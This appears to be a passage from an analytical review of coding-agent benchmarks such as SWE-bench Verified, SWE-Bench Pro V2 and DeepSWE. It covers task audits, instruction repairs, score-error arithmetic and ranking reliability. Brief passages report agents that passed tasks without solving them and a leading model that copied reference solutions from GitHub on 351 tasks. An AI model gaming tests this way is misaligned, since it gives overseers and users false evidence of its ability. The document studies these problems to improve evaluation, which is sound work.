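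In one audit, a language-model agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference fix, without running any code, and a person reviewed what it found. This flagged 161 tasks. In the other, four combinations of model and agent software attempted every task, and a model read each failed attempt to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. This flagged 54 tasks, of which 39 were new, for a total of 200. (OpenAI's agent review also arrived at 200, but that is a different list.)

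Twenty-three contracted engineers then checked every flag, each working in a programming language they use professionally. This took them 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, and the most common mistaken flag was that the instruction gave away the solution.

The engineers followed the rule that an instruction must state any behaviour that the reference fix adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the fix achieves it. They never changed a test to suit an instruction. If the flaw was in the tests or the grading set-up, they set the task aside. These tasks made up 73 of the 89 that Dan and colleagues discarded. The other 16 had repaired instructions, but the team removed them before release.

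A final review of the whole set led to many more edits. These are the totals, with each task counted once:

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
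| The grading set-up decides the result regardless of the patch | 228 | 19 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

V2 has 642 tasks. Dan and colleagues emphasise that they repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 (66%), but fewer than two-thirds of the instructions were bad. Of the 391 repairs, 167 changed an instruction and one changed a test. The other 223 changed only grading files, such as the script that runs the tests or the list of tests that count. If we exclude the last two kinds of defect in the table, 212 of the original tasks (29%) had something wrong with the instruction or the tests, which is very close to OpenAI's estimate.

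Grading can fail correct patches, as it did on a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The task is to replace an old setting, and every correct patch also updates a sample configuration file. The hidden tests include their own version of that file. The old grading script couldn't install it over the model's edited copy, so the script stopped with an error and the patch failed. Two models lost 44 runs in total to this fault. Someone who read only the instruction, the fix and the tests would find nothing wrong with such a task, so the kind of screening used for SWE-bench Verified wouldn't catch the fault.

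For Go projects, the script ran every test instead of only the relevant ones, and sometimes ran out of memory or time. For 47 tasks in JavaScript or TypeScript, the program that reads the test log matched results to the wrong files and lost some failures. Yu and colleagues found similar log-reading mistakes in SWE-bench. Dan and colleagues also tightened the conditions for running and grading agents, because some agents had passed tasks without solving them.

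Repairing the grading is an easy decision because the model still gets the same problem and has to pass the same tests. Choosing between repair and removal is harder for the 167 tasks with changed instructions, 119 of which had an unstated requirement.

Only 25 of these 119 repairs came from the flags that the engineers confirmed, and the final review added the other 94. Either the two audits missed most of the unstated requirements, or the final review filled in details that a competent developer could have worked out, and both are plausible. Most of the additions are short statements of an exact value, text, order or function signature, and the engineers' rule applies whether or not the existing code already settles such a detail. The rule is the narrow standard from the debate about SWE-bench Verified, under which only the written text counts. Here, though, a missing detail leads to an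 extra sentence rather than a rejected task.

Passing one audit was also poor evidence that a task would pass the next. In an earlier round, an automated audit had flagged 387 tasks, and engineers revised them until about 700 of the 731 passed. (Dan and colleagues don't explain how so many revisions fit with the final counts, in which only 167 instructions differ from the original.)

### The vuls task before and after repair

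Vuls is a program that checks a computer's software for known security flaws. One task is to make Vuls list the applications on a Mac. A Mac application is a folder with a name like `Sample.app`, and a file inside it gives the application's proper name and version.

The hidden test includes an application at `/System/Applications/Sample.app` whose name fields are unreadable. The test passes only if vuls lists this application as `Sample`, with an empty version number. The reference fix gets this name by removing `.app` from the folder's name.

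The original instruction didn't mention that step. It asked for names exactly as the system returns them, apart from surrounding spaces. Some agents therefore reported the folder's name, `Sample.app`, others returned the error text instead of a name, and every attempt failed. The word "exactly" made the instruction worse than incomplete, because it gave developers a reason not to cut anything off.

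In V2, the instruction is to use the enclosing folder's name, without the `.app` ending, if the proper name is unreadable, and to leave other unreadable fields empty. All five systems that Dan and colleagues tested then solved the task.

The repaired task is clearly fairer, but it is also easier in a way unrelated to `.app`. A developer with the original instruction had to realise that a name might be unreadable and decide how to handle it, while the new instruction includes both the case and the answer. When every system goes from failing to passing, some may have handled the case sensibly before and failed only because of the `.app` ending. Others, such as those that passed along the error text, had made a real mistake that the new instruction helps them avoid.

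The same ambiguity affects the wider results. Dan and colleagues report on 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 of which no set-up had solved before the repair. All the leading systems now solve 15. This is strong evidence that the old instructions lacked something the models needed, but not that all the failed patches were correct.

### Solving the task from the new text alone

To test each repair, Dan and colleagues had a second engineer write a solution from the edited instruction. This engineer had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix. The repair went ahead only if the solution passed the hidden tests. OpenAI's 2024 annotators had not run this kind of test.

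This is much better evidence than an annotator's opinion that a fix can be worked out from the report, because the engineer hasn't seen the fix. It would probably have exposed the flaw in pylint-4551.

One success shows that a developer can pass, but not that every correct solution will. Suppose that a share $p$ of competent developers would happen to choose what the test demands, while the rest would choose something equally good and fail. The chance that $k$ independent engineers all pass is

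$$p^k.$$

If $p$, the chance that an engineer makes the choice the test demands, is two-thirds, a single engineer approves the unfair task 67% of the time, while three in a row all approve it only 30% of the time. The check is therefore good at catching tests that demand arbitrary names, for which $p$ is tiny, and much weaker when the test demands the most popular of several reasonable choices.

This check also can't detect an instruction that explains too much. An instruction that dictated the fix line by line would pass every time, so if this were the only check, adding more detail would be the safest way to get a repair approved. Somebody also has to look for leaked solutions, as the engineers did. In one task from the encrypted email program Tutanota, the original instruction told the agent to update the error handling around a specific call in a specific function. The repaired version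 describes only which error the rest of the program should receive.

It is slightly unclear how many repairs got this check. According to the paper's summary, every revised instruction did, but the detailed description of the check comes before that of the final review, which edited another 116. If all 167 had a blind solution and the work fell within the 404 hours, the engineers had less than two and a half hours for each, even if they spent no time checking flags. That is fast for a benchmark whose fixes average 107 lines and whose tasks Deng and colleagues described as taking a professional hours to days.

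Having models write the trial solutions is cheaper. According to Dan and colleagues, another team checked its changes to 102 tasks this way in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026). But a model may have memorized the original fix and pass even though the text still lacks a needed detail, as GPT-5.2 did when it reproduced Django's `edit_only` setting from memory. A contracted engineer is far less likely to know the fix already.

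### Rewriting, loosening or dropping

Dan and colleagues could also have loosened the vuls test to accept both `Sample` and `Sample.app`. The model would still have had to notice the unreadable name by itself, so the task would have kept more of its original difficulty. They rule out this sort of repair because weakening a test to fit an instruction "changes what the benchmark measures". Rewriting the instruction to fit the test also changes what the benchmark measures, as it did in the vuls task.

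A better practical argument for leaving the tests alone is that a new instruction is easier to check than a loosened test. One engineer can check a new instruction by solving the task. To check a loosened test, people need a range of correct patches that should pass and wrong ones that should fail, and they have to decide which is which. For the vuls test, they would have to decide whether to also accept the application's full path as a name. Mistakes are easy to make, as when Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the Pylint test and it went too far.

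Another drawback of the rule against changing tests is that it led Dan and colleagues to discard 33 tasks because the tests missed part of the change or checked incidental details. They repaired only one. In a Flipt task about storing data for quick reuse, the tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong, so a patch that never stores anything would pass. One extra test that saved a value and read it back would catch that patch. The one repair, for a program called Teleport, added a check of this kind, so repair was possible in principle. Systems like UTBoost and SWE-ABS can suggest such tests. A strengthened test must itself be checked to make sure it doesn't reject good patches, but that seems worth doing to keep a task that already has a working environment and a clear instruction.

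Removing a task can't introduce a new mistake and takes the least work. For a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, the loss of precision is small. But removal changes the mix of tasks, and so shifts the average score up or down, depending on which flaws the screening finds. If vague reports tend to come from certain kinds of work, such as large new features, a benchmark that drops them all will provide little evidence about performance on that work.

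The best choice depends on what is missing. When a test requires an arbitrary name or an exact message, the maintainers should add it to the instruction, because programming skill would not help a model guess it. This may reveal a little about the structure of the fix, but that is a small loss. When the instruction leaves open a decision with two or three good answers, it is better for the test to accept all of them, provided that somebody can list them. Adding the developers' choice to the instruction is an acceptable second best.

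Removing a task makes more sense than repairing it if the missing information is what the task should test. A bug report may be so vague that the fix can be worked out only if the report states the cause of the bug. Adding the cause would make the task fair, but the task would no longer test whether a model can diagnose the bug. For a similar reason, Dan and colleagues discarded tasks whose tests check implementation details of the reference fix, since stating those details would give away the solution.

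Whether maintainers repair or remove flawed tasks, they should keep the original text and number each version of the benchmark. Researchers can then compare results on the old and new instructions, and nobody will mistake higher scores on easier tasks for a better model. Dan and colleagues also recommend versioning and publishing every grade, because they expect stronger agents to reveal more defects.

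### Tasks written from scratch

OpenAI went further after its July audit and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. It argued that developers write issues and pull requests for each other, often over a long discussion, and test the particular change they have made. There is no reason to expect the resulting report, fix and tests to form a self-contained problem. Repair can make them match better, but an author who writes all three for a benchmark can make them match from the start.

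A benchmark of this kind already existed in *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), which presents 113 tasks from the company Datacurve, most of them written by people who maintain or regularly contribute to the projects involved. The tasks cover 91 projects and five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, the task writers never submitted their solutions to the projects, so the fixes shouldn't turn up in later versions of the code. Each task has hand-written tests that check what the program does rather than how it is built.

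Testing behaviour reduces the need for long lists of requirements. Shi reports that the instructions average 2,158 characters, about half the length of those in SWE-Bench Pro, while the reference solutions have about five times as many lines. This leaves models more to work out. Some instructions still hint at a method so that agents can make progress. Shi would like to use models as additional judges so that the instructions can specify less.

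Datacurve also audited SWE-Bench Pro's tests and reports 8% false positives (wrong patches that pass) and 25% false negatives (correct patches that fail). The company has an obvious interest in the comparison. According to the published version of Shi's talk, the audit also measured disagreements between the tests and a judge, some of which may be the judge's mistakes. But the high share of false negatives fits what OpenAI and Dan and colleagues found.

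Tasks written for a benchmark avoid the question of whether a report describes a real bug, because they don't start from a user's report. For the same reason, they can't show how well a model copes with a report that might be wrong. Shi acknowledges that DeepSWE has too little bug localisation and refactoring compared with real engineering work. A company that wants to know whether an agent can handle its bug tracker learns more from mined reports, even edited ones.

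Writing tasks is also slow, which keeps the benchmark small. With 113 tasks, the margin of error for a model that solves half of them is about 9 points, compared with just under 4 for V2. Running each model several times, as Datacurve does, reduces the effect of luck in a single attempt but doesn't make the 113 tasks more representative.

Authors also make mistakes. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) applied each task's reference solution and ran the tests. All 113 tasks failed in the first run because Kim's computer lacked software that the grading program needs. After Kim installed it, four still failed, and they failed again when Kim ran each one alone. The cause could be a broken task, a test that fails at random or a change in the software environment since Datacurve built the task. The check took less than an hour and cost under a dollar. Kim found no record that Datacurve had run it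 before release, although SWE-bench's pipeline has included the same step since 2023.

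## How much do flawed tasks and screening change scores and rankings?

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed two-thirds of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, but the number of flawed tasks doesn't show how wrong the scores were. Overly strict tests lower scores and weak tests raise them, so the errors can partly cancel out.

### A simple model of the score

Let $a$ be the share of tasks for which a system writes a correct fix, $r$ the share of correct fixes that the tests reject, and $w$ the share of wrong fixes that they accept. The system's score is then

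$$S = a(1-r) + (1-a)w.$$

Suppose a system fixes 70% of the tasks correctly, and the tests reject 15% of correct fixes and accept 10% of wrong ones. The score is

$$0.70 \times 0.85 + 0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.625,$$

or 62.5%, which is 7.5 points too low. Anyone who knows $r$ and $w$ can work backwards from the score:

$$a = \frac{S-w}{1-r-w} = \frac{0.625-0.10}{0.75} = 0.70.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same formula to language models that grade answers. The correction comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on imperfect screening tests. Lee and colleagues point out that the direction of the error depends on how good the system is. The two errors balance when $a = w/(r+w)$, which is 40% in this example. A system that is right less often than that gets too high a score, and a better system gets too low a score. Gaps between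 systems also shrink, so a system that is really 10 points better than another scores only 7.5 points higher here.

The results on SWE-bench Verified allow a rough estimate of the real values. The top 30 systems score about 74% on average. The safer figure from SWE-ABS is that 15% of passing patches are wrong, which makes 11 of the 74 points undeserved. On the other side, the corrected count from Aggarwal and Hu's regrading suggests that the tests reject correct patches worth about 7 points. That gives

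$$a \approx 74 - 11 + 7 = 70\%, \qquad r \approx \frac{7}{70} = 10\%, \qquad w \approx \frac{11}{30} = 37\%.$$

$w$ is high because it is a share of the wrong patches, and strong systems write few of those. With these values, the average score is about 4 points too high, and gaps between systems shrink by almost half.

The estimate mixes two standards, though. SWE-ABS rejects patches that can't handle a numeric password, which the bug report never mentions. Aggarwal and Hu accept any reasonable fix for the problem the report describes. Applying the first standard throughout would lower $r$, and applying the second would lower $w$.

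For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models. The share they would merge was about 24 percentage points below the test scores, after adjusting for the maintainers' strictness (they accepted only 68% of the original human fixes). Some of their objections were about style, so wrong patches explain only part of the gap.

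METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. By contrast, the corrected regrading count implies that about a quarter of the top 30 systems' failed patches are correct. METR's sample is small (the 95% interval for 1 in 27 reaches 18%), and a patch can be correct without being good enough to merge. Some of METR's models were also much weaker, and weak models produce more incorrect patches. As systems improve, a growing share of the remaining failures will be due to flawed tests.

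### Why rankings can be wrong

If $r$ and $w$ were the same for every system, the ranking would be right apart from chance, because a higher $a$ would always give a higher score. When they differ, a worse system can come out ahead:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fixes ($a$) | 70% | 68% |
| Correct fixes rejected ($r$) | 15% | 8% |
| Wrong fixes accepted ($w$) | 10% | 15% |
| Score | 62.5% | 67.4% |

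Correcting both scores with system A's error rates makes this worse. The correction divides the gap by 0.75, so B's false lead grows from 4.9 points to 6.5. Fiedler (2026) found this kind of failure in real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler corrected two models' scores on biology questions with shared error rates, and the wrong model came out ahead with high confidence. One of the judges was much better at grading one model's answers than the other's, with $1-r-w$ at 0.38 for one and 0.09 for the other.

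Error rates on SWE-bench Verified seem to differ between systems too. In Aggarwal and Hu's regrading, one system would gain 33 tasks and another 60. If those patches and all the patches that originally passed are correct, $r$ is 8% for the first system and 14% for the second. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lower the score of the system that had ranked first by 16.6 points and that of the system that had ranked second by 12.0. If every patch that fails the stronger tests is wrong, $w$ is about 44% and 35%, respectively. Presumably a system loses fewer points to strict tests if it writes code the way the original developers did or has memorized their fixes.

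A flawed task distorts the ranking only when some systems pass it for reasons unrelated to skill. A task that no system can pass lowers every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

### Sampling error

Scores also vary by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urges researchers to report how precise their results are. For a system that scores 80% on 500 tasks, the 95% margin of error is

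$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}$$

either way. This covers both the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark and the luck of a single attempt at each one.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of twelve set-ups ten times on SWE-bench Verified to measure how much a single run's score depends on chance. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. In one set-up, the model Devstral 2 averaged 63.5% but ranged from 61.8% to 65.0%. Scores varied even at temperature 0, a setting that in theory makes a model give the same output every time. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that an improvement of two or three points in a single run may be just noise.

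The errors in the model above can easily be bigger than this margin, and adding tasks doesn't reduce them. With 5,000 tasks instead of 500, the margin would fall to 1.1 points, but system A's score would still be 7.5 points too low.

### GPT-4o before and after screening

With the best agent program OpenAI tried, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI took this as confirmation that the original benchmark underestimates what models can do.

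The two scores also imply a score on the tasks that OpenAI removed. Screening removed 68.3% of the sample and kept 31.7%, so if $x$ is GPT-4o's score on the removed tasks,

$$0.317 \times 0.332 + 0.683\,x = 0.16, \qquad x \approx 8\%.$$

This is only approximate. The 16% is for all 2,294 tasks, while OpenAI screened a random 1,699 of them. The final 500 are not a random sample of the tasks that passed screening, because OpenAI kept as many of the hard ones as it could. OpenAI also ran each program only once, so a few points of either score could be due to chance.

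Still, an 8% solve rate means the removed tasks can't all be impossible. If each task were either impossible or sound, and GPT-4o solved 33% of the sound ones, about a quarter would be sound. That fits OpenAI's description of its filter as probably overzealous. The true share would be lower if GPT-4o passed some flawed tasks because the tests were weak or it had memorized the fix, and higher if the sound tasks that OpenAI removed were harder than average.

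Another possible explanation for the rise is that screening simply left easier tasks. Annotators thought that 77.8% of the original tasks would take less than an hour, compared with 91% in SWE-bench Verified. Even if GPT-4o had failed every longer task, this shift alone would have raised its score only from 16% to

$$16\% \times \frac{91}{77.8} \approx 18.7\%.$$

To check more directly whether scores rose only because the mix of easy and hard tasks changed, OpenAI compared scores within each difficulty level, averaged over all the programs it tried. These scores rose too, most clearly in the two easiest levels, which have the most tasks. If only the mix had changed, they would have stayed the same, as they roughly did for SWE-bench Lite.

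The rise within each level rules out a simple change in the mix of difficulty levels, but it doesn't show that all the removed tasks were unfair. Annotators estimated how long each fix would take assuming the task had no problems. A vague report can make a fair task harder without changing that estimate, and screening removes vague reports. Some of the rise may therefore come from clearer reports rather than from removing impossible tasks.

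### Dropping other groups of tasks

The same arithmetic works for any group of tasks. If screening removes a share $k$ of the benchmark, and a system had scored $x$ on the removed tasks, its score changes by

$$\frac{k}{1-k}\,(S-x).$$

The change depends on how many tasks go and on how much worse the system did on them. The last row below is from Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that explains why its own evaluations leave out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers:

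| Tasks dropped | Whose score | Score on the dropped tasks | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.3%, after OpenAI's 2024 screening | GPT-4o | About 8% | 16% to 33.2% |
| 23%, flagged by Aggarwal and Hu | Average of the top 30 systems | 31% | 74% to 88% |
| 13.6%, misaligned according to Wang and colleagues | Average of 131 systems | About 18 points below their usual score | Up 2.8 points |
| 3.2%, unreliable on Epoch AI's computers | GPT-5 mini | About 63% | 59.9% to 59.8% |

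Aggarwal and Hu flagged fewer than twice as many tasks as Wang and colleagues, but dropping the tasks they flagged would raise scores about five times as much. One reason is that systems can still pass many of the misaligned tasks Wang and colleagues flagged, for instance when the reference fix is incomplete. The two studies also covered different sets of systems. Because the choice of excluded tasks can affect scores, companies should publish which tasks they leave out. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

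Wang and colleagues also recalculated the leaderboard without their 68 misaligned tasks. Of the 131 systems, 84 (64%) changed rank, mostly by one or two places. One system rose five places and two fell four, and nine of the top ten positions changed. Score changes ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 4.5.

The systems are so close together that almost any change to the tasks would reorder them, which makes the 64% figure less striking. In a later list of the top 30, only 43 tasks separate first from last, an average gap of about 1.5 tasks between neighbours. Dropping 68 tasks at random would also change many ranks. Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison with random removal, so it isn't clear how many of the 84 changes are due to misalignment. The average gain of 2.8 points is better evidence that misaligned tasks are unusually hard, because random removal would leave the average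 about the same.

Systems ranked one or two places apart were never clearly different. Larger changes are probably more concerning, such as when some systems moved four or five places.

### What an audit of failures can and can't find

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If OpenAI's reviewers were right about all 82, at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark is flawed. Applying the 59.4% rate to all 500 tasks would overstate the share that are flawed, because flawed tasks are much more likely than sound ones to be among the 138.

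Other results show that this selection is strong. Wang and colleagues found misalignment in 41% of the tasks that no system had solved, but in only 5.7% of those that more than 100 systems had solved. Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 systems solve and 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those systems solve. If 5% of the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit are flawed, those 18 tasks raise the total number of flawed tasks from 82 to 100, or 20% of the benchmark.

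Auditing failures also finds overly strict tests but misses weak ones, which accept incorrect patches. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests rejected previously passing patches in half of the tasks. Correcting only one kind of error can make scores less accurate. By the rough estimates above, the average system fixes 70% of the tasks correctly but scores 74%. Repairing every strict test but no weak ones would raise the score to 81%.

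Removing tasks that models fail automatically raises their scores. If a system solves 400 of 500 tasks and auditors remove 82 of the 100 it fails, its score rises from 80% to 96%, whether those tasks were flawed or just difficult. The higher score is therefore not evidence that the removed tasks were flawed. Auditors need evidence that doesn't depend on the score, such as a correct patch that the tests reject. To be fair to all systems, they should also check some of the tasks that models pass.

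### Why estimates for SWE-bench Verified differ

Estimates of how much of the benchmark is flawed range from 5% to 23%:

| Estimate | Tasks examined | What counts as a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain: 5 to 10% | 40 of the 85 that none of five leading systems solved | An unclear report or an overly restrictive test |
| Wang and colleagues: 13.6% | All 500 | A mismatch between the report and the pull request, including a defective reference fix |
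| OpenAI: at least 16.4% | The 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | A problem that makes the task extremely difficult or impossible |
| Aggarwal and Hu: 23% | All 500, read by two language models | A test that at least one reasonable fix would fail |

Brand and Denain had to extrapolate from 40 tasks, of which they judged 35% invalid. If that rate holds for all the unsolved tasks, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. The figure rises to 10% if the rate also holds for tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved. Both figures assume that every task solved by three or more systems is valid. Epoch AI, which published the estimate in 2025, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still quotes the estimate of 5 to 10%.

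The lowest and highest estimates differ partly because they count flaws of different severity. Of the 117 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, 78 are only mildly overspecified. The other 39 received the worst score, 4, and make up 8% of the benchmark, which is within Brand and Denain's range.

Wang and colleagues looked for different flaws. They counted only one task whose test demands unspecified text, and it wasn't django-16667, whose test requires "0-0-0". Nearly half of their misaligned tasks have a defective reference fix, which the other researchers would usually not count as a flaw. Their 68 tasks and Aggarwal and Hu's 117 must overlap somewhat, but the number of tasks in at least one of the two groups could be anywhere from 117 to 185, or 23 to 37% of the benchmark.

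None of the four estimates was designed to count weak tests. Counting every task in which stronger tests catch a wrong patch would raise the total to more than half of the tasks. A claim like "20% of SWE-bench Verified is broken" therefore means little unless it defines "broken".

The flaws are also concentrated in the longer tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged 13% of the tasks that annotators expected to take under 15 minutes, 25% of those expected to take up to an hour, and 58% of the 45 expected to take longer. A score on those 45 tasks alone is probably the least reliable score the benchmark can give, even though it might look like a good measure of how models handle difficult work.

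### How a model can score 80% when 30% of tasks are broken

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. If broken tasks were always impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 70%, but the best pass rate at the time was already 80.3%.

The top score corresponds to passing 587 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI's agent review found 200 broken tasks, which leaves 531 sound ones. Even if the top-scoring model solved all of those, it must also have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 28% of them. The engineers' review found 249 broken tasks, which raises the minimum to 105, or 42%.

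Weak tests can explain some of these passes but not all, because they were the main flaw in only about 30 of the broken tasks according to the agents and 69 according to the engineers. The model may also have guessed or remembered details that the instructions leave out, and the reviewers may have called some fair tasks broken.

Agents with internet access can also look up the answer. During their repairs, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of these. The loss of 114 tasks is about 16% of the benchmark, a larger change than many kinds of screening would make. It isn't known how much copying contributed to the 80.3%.

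With an overall score of 80.3%, the model could have scored anywhere from 73% to 100% on the sound tasks. The lower limit assumes it passed all 200 tasks that the agents counted as broken, and it falls to 70% with the engineers' count. The overall score therefore doesn't show that the model solves 80% of the sound tasks. Dividing it by 0.7 isn't a valid correction either, because that gives an impossible 115%. OpenAI could show the actual score by publishing the model's results on the sound tasks alone.

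### What can scores near 99% still distinguish?

On the 642 repaired tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, the best system scores 99.4%. These are some of the results from Dan and colleagues, who also selected a Hard set of 51 tasks:

| Model | All 642 tasks | 95% interval | The 51 Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.4 to 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 98.0 to 99.6% | 92.2% |
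| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 95.2 to 98.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 92.9 to 96.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 91.4 to 94.9% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 84.4 to 89.6% | 52.9% |

The full set can't show which of the top two models is better. Opus 5 failed four tasks and Fable 5.1 failed six, so a couple of faulty tests or a lucky run could reverse their order. Even if they failed entirely different tasks, a benchmark would need roughly 6,000 tasks for a gap that small to exceed the margin of error. Dan and colleagues agree that small differences among the strongest systems are not differences in capability. The 12-point gap between Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5, however, is far too big to be chance.

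In the error model, no system can score above $1-r$ unless the tests accept wrong patches more readily than correct ones. The 99.4% score therefore means that the tests reject almost none of Opus 5's correct patches. It does not show that $w$ is low, because nearly every patch could pass either because the patches are correct or because the tests are weak. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks with inadequate tests and confirmed that an empty patch fails every task, but a subtly wrong patch is much harder to catch than an empty one. They also acknowledge that models may have memorised the fixes.

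The Hard set spreads the systems' scores out more, but the way Dan and colleagues chose its tasks affects the results. A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it, so a family whose failures counted towards the selection is bound to look worse on the set. Engineers then edited 39 of the 51 instructions, which may have made some of the tasks easier.

The choice of tasks can change which model ranks higher: Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 1.7 points above Sonnet 5 on the full set but 29 points below it on the Hard set. Gemini failed 33 tasks, 21 of them Hard, while Sonnet 5 failed 44, 6 of them Hard. Which model is better depends on whether a user cares more about solving difficult tasks or about not failing ordinary ones.

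When nearly all systems pass, it also makes sense to compare the resources they use. Kimi K3 solved 96.0% of the tasks with an agent program called Pi, using 1.3 million tokens per solved task, and 97.5% with another called mini-swe-agent, using 2.6 million. Dan and colleagues also suggest using the benchmark to check new versions of a product for faults. If a new version fails a task that all recent systems solve, its developers should find out why.
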